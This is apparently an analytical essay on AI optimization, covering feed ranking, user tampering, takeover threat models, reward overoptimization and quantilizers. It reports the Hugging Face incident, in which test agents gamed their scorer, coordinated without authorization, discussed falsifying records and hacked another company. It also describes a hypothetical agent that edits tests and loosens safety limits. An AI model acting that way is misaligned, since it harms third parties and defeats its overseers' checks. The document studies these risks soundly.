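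The experiments may also overstate the effects. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. Their experiment and the one by Stray and colleagues also took place around a presidential election. Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among people who use X only occasionally.

The experiments may understate the effects, mainly because each one changed a few thousand feeds and left the rest of the platform unchanged. If a company changed its ranking for everyone, writers would learn which posts now succeed and write more of them, an effect that no experiment on individual users can capture. Milli and colleagues point out that this adaptation also affects the comparison feed, because a chronological list of recent posts includes posts written in response to the ranking.

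Small average effects can matter at this scale. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the team behind the five alternative feeds, concedes that 0.03 SD is a small change but argues that it is still important. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve, the most hostile 5% of people are a concern, and a new feed lowers everyone's hostility by 0.03 SD. The share above the original threshold falls from 5% to about 4.7%, which is about 300,000 fewer people among 100 million users. This assumes that everyone shifts equally, which nobody has shown, and an equal shift toward more hostility would put about as many additional people above the threshold.

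The evidence is strongest that ranking changes what people see. There is fairly good evidence that this slightly changes how they feel about political opponents, but weak evidence that engagement ranking has caused much of the long rise in polarization.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender that maximizes engagement over months might do better by changing its users into people who are easier to engage. A ranker that only predicts a user's next reaction doesn't gain from changing the user. Micah Carroll and colleagues made this argument in 2022, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans call the behavior user tampering.

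Suppose a recommender shows a reader one post a day. The reader clicks on local news 50% of the time and initially clicks on outrage 40% of the time. Each outrage post raises the chance of clicking on the next one by 2 percentage points, up to a limit of 80%. The table gives the expected clicks from always showing one or the other.

| Days that count toward the score | Local news | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
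| 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 19.8 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks over the next few days shows local news, while one that maximizes clicks over a month shows outrage, accepting fewer clicks at first because the reader will change and click more later. Both systems have the same narrow objective, and choosing the better of two plans takes only one bit of optimization. They differ in the period over which they count clicks, so a cap on search effort alone would not prevent the second system from choosing outrage.

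The support for this comes from theory and simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by reinforcement learning on simulated readers, and it learned to polarize them early so that its later recommendations would succeed more reliably. Carroll and colleagues, also working with simulated users, proposed using records of past behavior to predict how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, and penalizing shifts beyond those that would happen without its influence. These studies show that a long-term optimizer will change users to improve its later results if it can. They can't show how much it could change real people, because the researchers specify how simulated people respond.

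Gauthier and colleagues supply part of the missing evidence by showing that a few weeks of the ranked feed changed which accounts people chose to follow. But their experiment does not indicate that X's system made that change because it would increase later engagement. The null results from Meta also count against large and easy shifts, at least over a few months and among people who had already used ranked feeds for years.

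A ranker that only predicts immediate reactions could still come to change its users' tastes through live experiments. If a company tests 50 sets of weights for three months and keeps whichever brings the most people back, it may select weights that gradually change what its users like. No part of the system would have planned this, and the engineers might see only that more users returned. Selection alone can produce this effect, but outsiders can't check how often it does without access to the companies' experiments.

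### Addictive design in court

Courts have begun to consider design that keeps people on a platform. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court documents as KGM. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said her early use addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial.

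Jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers instead pointed to features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. An endless feed removes a point where the reader might otherwise stop, without improving the choice of any single post.

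Recommendation algorithms were also part of her claim, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). The lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents, including one showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although the platform requires users to be at least 13. Companies also use how often users return as one of the measures for choosing between rankers.

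The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta paying 70% of each. Meta argued that KGM's troubles had other causes, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media. Both companies said they would appeal. In June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported.

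This lawsuit was a test case for similar ones filed by thousands of families. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found Meta liable on a different complaint, that it exposed minors to sexually explicit material and predators. The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* also reports that Australia has restricted children's use of social media and that the UK was piloting a ban for under-16s.

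The verdict is limited evidence about the effect of ranking posts by predicted engagement. KGM's lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that social media caused her illness. The jury also considered several features together, so its decision doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

The small average effects in the experiments don't contradict the verdict either. If a feed lowered the well-being of 1% of its users by one standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD. That is less than half the size of the polarization effect that Stray and colleagues needed thousands of participants to detect. They and Piccardi and colleagues also studied only adults, whereas KGM was a child when she began.

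## Whether catastrophe requires both broad knowledge and strong optimization

A feed ranker can do harm with a narrow world model and one quick pass over a thousand posts. AI risk researchers worry most about a much worse outcome, in which AI systems gain control over people and keep it. One reassuring argument is that only a system with both broad knowledge and strong optimization could take over, so limiting either one would prevent it.

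### Why a takeover seems to need both

An AI system planning to seize control of a country would have to predict how soldiers, banks, engineers and voters would behave, including how they would respond once they noticed the attempt. A system that knows only chess positions can't represent such a plan.

Broad knowledge alone isn't enough for a catastrophe, because almost every plan that a system can represent would fail. If a plan has 50 steps and each works 90% of the time, the plan succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If each step works 99% of the time, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Finding steps that reliable, while people try to block them, takes a great deal of search.

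Search can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. AlphaEvolve tests thousands of programs and keeps what works, which is possible because a failed program does almost no harm. A failed coup alerts everyone, so a planner can't find a good plan by attempting thousands of coups. It has to do most of its trying inside its own world model, where errors about people become errors in the plan. This is the best reason to think that a takeover needs both broad knowledge and strong optimization.

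Writers on AI risk disagree about how much breadth that means. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in nearly every domain that matters, which would include any skill a takeover needs. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks for less. He worries about systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
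- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith thinks the same is probably true of self-driving cars. A strategically aware planner could predict the consequences of resisting shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

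Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with strategic awareness, agentic planning and advanced capability. Strategic awareness is a kind of broad knowledge, but it doesn't require knowing chemistry or French history. Agentic planning requires run-time search, with no minimum strength. The need for strong optimization comes mainly from advanced capability, since beating the best humans at strategy or hacking means achieving results that few people could. Carlsmith's conditions therefore require less than general intelligence. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. He calls the estimate highly unstable.

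He concentrates on systems that seek power because they would resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people removing it.

Drexler expects strongly optimized components to have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He also expects the skills that let a system improve AI algorithms to arrive before superhuman skill at modeling the world, setting world-changing goals and carrying out a workable plan to seize control. People could then put the early skills to ordinary use first. This is less reassuring now, because language models learned a great deal about people and institutions from text long before they could do much AI research. Their knowledge wasn't superhuman, so his ordering could still hold at that level.

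### Narrow systems that could do great harm

In the discussion under Ngo's post on Drexler's model, Wei Dai disputed that catastrophe requires broad knowledge. He argued that many services that reduce risk seem to need high-level general reasoning, especially those meant to deal with weaknesses in people's judgment, while many that increase risk can be technical problem solvers or narrow optimizers. He expected the dangerous services to arrive first, which would make a world of AI services quite unsafe and hard to make safe. He thought general agents would be highly unsafe by default but that safety research might eventually fix them. Ngo called this a good point and withdrew the closing sentences of his post.

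Dai also said that nobody had worked out which services depend on which, so any forecast of safety in such a world is very uncertain. That uncertainty also applies to his own ordering. Some protective services are narrow too, such as a program that finds and repairs flaws in software. Drexler expects AI services to help detect bad actors and defend against them.

Dai's narrow services can contribute to a catastrophe without taking over anything. A person can supply the aim, the overall plan and the knowledge of the world, and use a service for one step that was previously too hard. His argument is compatible with the claim that an AI takeover requires both broad knowledge and strong optimization, but it shows that this claim doesn't cover every catastrophe.

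Drug design provides a published example. Companies use AI to search for promising new compounds, and predictions of toxicity normally help them avoid harmful ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a thought experiment about deliberately optimizing for harm became a computer demonstration, in which this kind of software generated toxic compounds, including possible chemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents the paper as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI in drug discovery. The software stayed as narrow as before when its objective changed, and it needed no knowledge of governments or human behavior.

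Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because the world already has more than enough chemical weapons. If an attacker's main difficulty is making and using a weapon, a list of new candidates adds little. That is a good reason not to treat the demonstration as a sign of coming catastrophe. The argument is weaker for other fields, where a hard search may be the main obstacle.

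Pathogens are a more extreme case. Carlsmith notes that they and computer viruses resemble a power-seeking AI more closely than nuclear waste does, though they lack the agency and intelligence he is worried about. A biological virus has no world model and makes no plans, but natural selection has strongly optimized its ability to spread, and pandemics have killed millions of people. But a virus can't foresee a vaccine, and if a vaccine stops the virus, only further mutation and selection can get around it. A strategically aware planner could prepare for the vaccine before anyone had made it.

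### Many weak systems together

Some cases also seem to show that catastrophe doesn't require strong optimization. Suppose a good applicant applies to 20 firms, and each firm's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the firms use different programs with independent errors, the chance that all 20 reject this person is 1 in 10²⁰. If they all use the same program, and it always treats the same application the same way, the chance is 1 in 10. A shared program that rejects half of all applicants could shut a large group of people out of work, even though it applies only about one bit of selection.

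Effects like this add up through wide use, as they do with feeds, but it is less clear that they could amount to a catastrophe. Carlsmith argues that such systems can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and that they won't fight to keep that power when people try to stop them. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

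His argument is convincing when the harm is obvious and people agree about it. Drexler describes cases where they wouldn't agree, because one person's service may threaten another person's job or privacy. Both can have legitimate interests, so correcting the harm becomes a political dispute. The limit also depends on how much people have handed over. Software that sorts job applications has far more power when every employer in a country uses it.

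Weak systems can also combine into a strong one. Carlsmith counts a group of smaller systems as having advanced capability if together they can do the task, and he allows that a planner may consist of parts that don't plan. Drexler warns that linked services could develop risky, agent-like behavior that nobody intended. Unlike the programs in the hiring example, which never interact, linked services can pass results to each other, so the group may search much better than any member could. A takeover by such a group would still take strong optimization, but an inspector who tested the members one at a time would miss the group's optimization power.

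### How general a system must be for hard tasks

This leaves open whether developers can build an AI system that gets strong results on very hard tasks without the system also gaining the knowledge needed for a takeover. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this question in writing in 2021.

Ngo noted that people once regarded chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost everything else. The systems that mastered Go, StarCraft and protein folding were also much less general than people had expected. He expected this pattern to last until after AI had surpassed humans at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

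Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ends, but not with one designing molecular machines that protein-built factories could manufacture. He called these problems of different orders, and thought it was no coincidence that only the engineering problem offered a way to change the world's course.

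According to Ngo, Yudkowsky also held that very good theorem proving and influencing the world are closer than people expect. This seems to conflict with his remark about the Riemann hypothesis. The two claims may be compatible if a specialist might solve a closed mathematical problem, while a system that proved theorems through general intelligence would already have most of what it needs to influence people.

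Ngo argued against such a core of general intelligence by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are very similar, and he thought the two lines had separated too recently for a major change in the underlying algorithms to be likely. He attributed the gap in abilities mostly to small adaptations and to culture, which lets skills accumulate over generations. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so he didn't expect them to make the same sudden leap across many fields. Yudkowsky said that he had a more detailed picture of what systems like GPT-3 lacked, but that publishing a correct list would tell people how to build the dangerous thing. His reason may be sincere, but others can't evaluate that part of his case without the list.

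They also disagreed about systems that only give answers. Yudkowsky sees little difference between an AI that writes plans and an agent, because someone can turn the AI into an agent by connecting its output to a motor. He asked which limited set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring a dangerously general system to answer them. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if it selects its output to promote an objective of its own, which a system that only answers questions can do. A language model that continues the prompt "the following is an excellent business plan" doesn't count merely because its text contains a plan.

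The two positions come closer on training. Ngo thought most of the danger would come from open-ended reinforcement learning, which he expected to take longer because real-world feedback is slow. Yudkowsky said he could agree with one reading of Ngo's view of the training he expected, but only because the tasks were bounded, and that human feedback contributed little or nothing.

Progress since then hasn't settled the dispute. AlphaEvolve has broken mathematical records, which both of them had allowed for. The models that write its programs are much broader than a chess engine, so Ngo's pattern of narrow systems solving hard problems no longer describes the field well. But those models are broad because developers trained them on broad text, which doesn't prove that the problems required breadth.

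### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had given a narrow hacking test broke into another company's systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden item of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, but many found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. Some of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), no attacker directed them.

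Two researchers from METR, which evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They infer the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

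Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the correct flags, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check the method as well, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they judged that it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

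OpenAI's own explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, attributes the incident to four patterns of behavior: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common, and the training had reinforced them. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

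Agents could adopt each other's goals very directly. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the rest.

Accounts of the motive still differ. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares them and notes that Hugging Face's investigators thought an agent was looking for solutions stored there. OpenAI also says looking up solutions was a main motive, but that most agents already had the correct flag. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

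The first step of the explanation has some experimental support. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested a group in which half of the agents couldn't finish their work, and those agents asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. The experiment didn't cover the later steps.

The incident weakens the case for relying on narrow tasks for safety. The objective was extremely narrow, but the models had broad competence and OpenAI let them apply very large amounts of reasoning to it. The agents also pooled their work, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. After the agents had the right flag, they kept working to make it more certain that the flag would count.

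They were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so days of effort didn't improve the score. This supports the idea that strong search needs an accurate world model to achieve its goal. Hugging Face still suffered the intrusion, because a mistaken plan can do as much damage along the way as a correct one.

By Carlsmith's conditions, the agents planned and were very capable at hacking, which is on his list of tasks that bring power. Their strategic awareness looks less consistent. They sought access and credentials because these might be useful later, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. But when they discussed falsifying records of their actions, the reasoning the investigators saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, never about the people who might read the records. Nothing in either account suggests they wanted lasting power over anyone.

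People stopped the agents, though slowly. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on July 20. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

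The model's breadth and strength don't fully explain the outcome either. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The same trained model can therefore be much more or less dangerous depending on how people set it up.

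### Which harms need which dimension

| Kind of harm | Breadth the AI needs | Optimization the AI needs | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover against resistance | good knowledge of people and institutions | strong search at run time | very little |
| Accident | none in particular | none in particular | access to something important |
| Misuse | can be narrow | strong on at least one hard step | a person's aim, plan and remaining skills |
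| Gradual harm | can be narrow | can be weak in each system | wide use, and people's reluctance to stop |

A system needs only access to cause an accident. A simple program that opens a dam's gates can flood a town if its sensor fails, without any search or knowledge of the town, but its access limits the damage. The agents in July extended their own access, which they could do only because they had broad skills and searched persistently. When a system combines breadth and optimization, the limit on the damage it could cause is hard to state in advance.

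The AI capabilities needed for misuse depend on the user's own expertise. An expert may want a powerful narrow tool for a single step, as in Dai's argument. Someone with no expertise would need a broad system that also supplies the knowledge for the other steps, and such a system might help many people who could previously do little. A developer who checks only for extremely strong narrow abilities could miss the risk from broad systems.

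Gradual harm depends most on how many people use the systems and how similar those systems are. It can also make a takeover easier. If people have already handed hiring, policing and power supplies to AI, a takeover plan has fewer steps left. If each step has a 90% chance of working, cutting the plan from 50 steps to 10 raises its chance of success from about 0.5% to about 35%, even if the system carrying it out is no more capable.

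## Limiting how hard a system optimizes

Strong search makes a takeover more feasible, but it can also cause problems in less extreme cases, because almost every score developers use is a proxy for what they want. Some researchers therefore want systems that pursue an objective without pushing it as far as possible, an approach Arbital calls mild optimization.

The case for limiting optimization starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a reward model has learned from human ratings that longer answers are usually better. Choosing longer answers helps at first, because two paragraphs often explain more than one line, but choosing the longest possible answer produces ten pages that people don't want.

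### Overoptimization curves

Researchers had often seen this effect, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Drawing accurate curves takes many human ratings, which are expensive, so the team replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

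The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. The team measured distance from the original model as d, the square root of the relative entropy in nats, and fitted two formulas for the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how much optimization helps early on, and β describes how quickly it goes wrong. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

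The best-of-n formula is a parabola. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times as many nats. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | Relative entropy (nats) | Samples per answer | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
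| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Stopping at a quarter of the nats needed to reach the peak still gives three quarters of the best possible gain, for any values of α and β. In this example, that takes 6 samples instead of 150. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the nats of its peak.

Larger proxies were overoptimized more slowly. Training a proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same relative entropy, although Gao and colleagues had thought the larger one might overoptimize sooner. The larger model gained less because it started out better.

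Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as the ten-page ones. Random error in the proxy can't explain it. If a proxy's score equals true quality plus independent noise with the same bell-curve spread, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is real, so more optimization still helps. They didn't expect to see a model deliberately manipulate its judge, because their models were too weak for that, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how to deceive their scorer attempted something close to such manipulation.

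The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judges. A system optimized against people can exploit their mistakes too, and this experiment couldn't measure that.

### What later work found

One response is to do without a reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. People's choices are a limited sample of what they want, so training can still overoptimize a proxy.

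Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on relative entropy in nats, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

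gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The best of N random draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of these are relevant to the prompt, the data can't support a choice better than the best of about 2pM draws. A limit of K nats allows roughly the best of e^K draws. The lower of these two limits determines the gain.

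If p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the data supports about 8.7 nats of optimization. Ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more, so a little more feedback doesn't justify optimizing much harder. The theory describes the most that an ideal proxy could achieve. Extra optimization is wasted but harmless with an ideal proxy, whereas with a real proxy it exploits the proxy's errors.

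Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the peak gain each time. Gains grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that gains grow very slowly. They found each peak by checking the gold model's score, which developers can't do when the true score depends on human opinion.

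In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when a highly capable system optimizes a fixed proxy. Their theory covers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system reached them. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and does no harm. An extremely capable robot maximizing a random objective would rearrange the world into something useless to people. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the levels of these two robots.

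Under certain conditions, a perfect optimizer provably stays above the threshold only if its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The proxy needs roughly the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one turns out to be achievable. If picking out one outcome takes 1,000 bits and only one in a million safe outcomes is achievable, the proxy needs hundreds of millions of bits.

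In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. A weaker agent might not get any of its code accepted.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer can supply very little information, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure give better results than uninformed behavior. The theorem does not provide a way to find that level.

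The argument's main weakness is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that a blackout in one city is bad gives no information about whether a blackout in the next is bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and also consider groups of similar outcomes. They still expect the number to be huge, but only because they assume that if one outcome in a group is out of reach, so are the others. A broad group such as "the grid runs normally" is nearly always achievable, in which case the multiplier shrinks to about one. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a system that learns values from scratch than for one that already has a good idea of what people consider normal.

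### Stopping at "good enough"

A satisficing system accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold. The broomstick in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" could then stop after a few buckets, but it could also flood the workshop or turn itself into a maximizer, because those plans can reach the threshold too.

Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* explains why a satisficer might become a maximizer. Suppose a system accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine paperclips. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected total, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so replacing the satisficer with a maximizer can only raise the expected total. If the satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may therefore be an easier way to reach its target than following a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers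 are as dangerous as maximizers unless very careful rules prevent every version of this move.

A commenter called BruceyB described a game show in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer beforehand. The contestant wants an expected nine paperclips and faces a coin toss. It gets 8 if it loses, and if it wins it can either accept 9 or refuse and get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, since that meets its target, so its expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9, so its expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Another reader replied that a satisficer could commit in advance to a whole strategy, including refusing the 9, without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer.

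Other readers objected that a satisficer whose present plans already meet its target has no reason to change. That is right, but it also has no reason not to. Armstrong's argument shows that satisficing permits maximizing, not that satisficers will usually choose it. One commenter identified the gap by asking what the system does when several plans are good enough. Unless a designer specifies this, satisficing only sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable, and the acceptable ones can include extreme plans.

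It also matters whether the designer caps the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. Suppose a gamble has one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips. Its expected total is 10, so a system that aims for an expected total of nine would accept it, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If the designer instead gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, the gamble becomes almost worthless. But the system is then maximizing a capped score, and like the broomstick, it has a reason to keep making the ninth paperclip more certain.

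Limiting effort leaves the same loophole if building a maximizer is easy, because the system could build one without exceeding its limit. Arbital therefore argues that any measure of mildness should include the optimization done by whatever the system creates.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximizer would choose the most profitable plan even if that plan made its money by crashing the market.

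A quantilizer starts from a baseline that assigns a probability to each possible plan. For the trading system, this could be how often competent human traders choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction q of the baseline probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their baseline probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks a plan from the best 1% of what human traders would do.

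The designer may not know which plans are harmful, but can still limit the expected harm. Dropping the worst 99% of the baseline makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before, and no plan rises by more than that. In general,

quantilizer's probability of a plan ≤ baseline probability / q.

Now give each plan a cost of zero or more, which the designer doesn't need to know. The expected cost is the sum, over all plans, of probability times cost. Replacing each probability with its upper limit gives

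quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) × baseline's expected cost.

To apply this to a disaster, let the cost be 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is the disaster's probability. If human traders would cause a crash once in a million plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in ten thousand plans. It reaches that limit only if every plan that leads to a crash is among the most profitable 1%. A maximizer has no such limit, because it chooses the most profitable plan every time, even if that plan causes a crash.

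This also partly answers Armstrong's objection. For a satisficer, rewriting itself as a maximizer is as acceptable as any other plan that meets the target. A quantilizer whose baseline is the behavior of human traders is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as they are, and they almost never build maximizers.

Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, which is at most n times as likely as its appearing in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore makes any disaster at most 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline, just as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does. The quantilizer optimizes more under the same limit, because its picks land on average in the top 0.5% of the baseline, compared with about the top 1% for best-of-100. An operator who can sample from a language model can approximate either method at run time. Training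 a network to behave like a quantilizer by itself is harder. A writer for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, called it an open problem in a discussion under one of the group's newsletters.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the baseline. If one in a thousand of human traders' plans caused a crash, the guarantee at q = 0.01 would only limit the probability of a crash to one in ten. A baseline learned from records may also be least accurate about rare events, which matter most here.

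Quantilizing also rules out most discoveries. If a baseline would produce a certain result only once in a billion tries, a quantilizer would need a q of around one billionth to find it reliably, and the limit on expected harm would be a billion times the baseline's expected harm. Arbital raises the concern that a quantilizer would fall short of very good long-term outcomes because they are similarly improbable given the current state of the world. AlphaEvolve doesn't need this limit and can search much harder, because its failed programs are nearly harmless.

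### When choices add up

The bound applies to a single choice, but most useful systems make many. Suppose a trading system makes ten decisions in a row and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1. Each step can make a given action 10 times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10^10 (ten billion) times as likely.

For example, suppose a crash requires ten unusual trades in a row, and a human trader would make each of them 6% of the time. The chance that the human makes all ten is 0.06^10, or about one in 1.7 trillion. If all ten trades look profitable, the quantilizer can make each one 60% of the time, which raises the chance of the crash to about one in 165.

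If each decision can cause only its own separate loss, and earlier decisions don't affect later ones, then each expected loss rises by at most 10 times, and so does the total. The limit grows to ten billion times only for harms that depend on a combination of choices, such as a plan to take over a company's servers or a gradual campaign to win someone's trust.

A designer can keep the risk bound from growing with each step by quantilizing whole plans. Choosing from the best 10% of complete ten-step plans makes any disaster at most 10 times as likely as under the baseline. But this applies only about 3.3 bits of optimization to the entire plan, while choosing from the best 10% of actions at each step applies about 33. The fraction chosen from sets both the risk bound and the amount of optimization, so a quantilizer can't optimize strongly over a long project and still guarantee that the project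 is nearly as safe as the baseline.

### Penalties on relative entropy

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty. The training objective is the reward minus β times the model's relative entropy from the original model. This β is unrelated to the one in the overoptimization curves. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the original. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings they used.

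Relative entropy is an average, so a limit on it can allow a large change in the probability of a rare event. Suppose a disaster has one chance in a million under the original model. Raising that to 10%, with everything else left in proportion, gives a relative entropy of only about 1.06 nats. A quantilizer with the same relative entropy has a q of about 0.35 and could raise the chance to no more than three in a million.

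*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly optimizing an imperfect reward can turn out. It models the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and the result depends on how common very large errors are. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially as the values grow. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, it falls more slowly.

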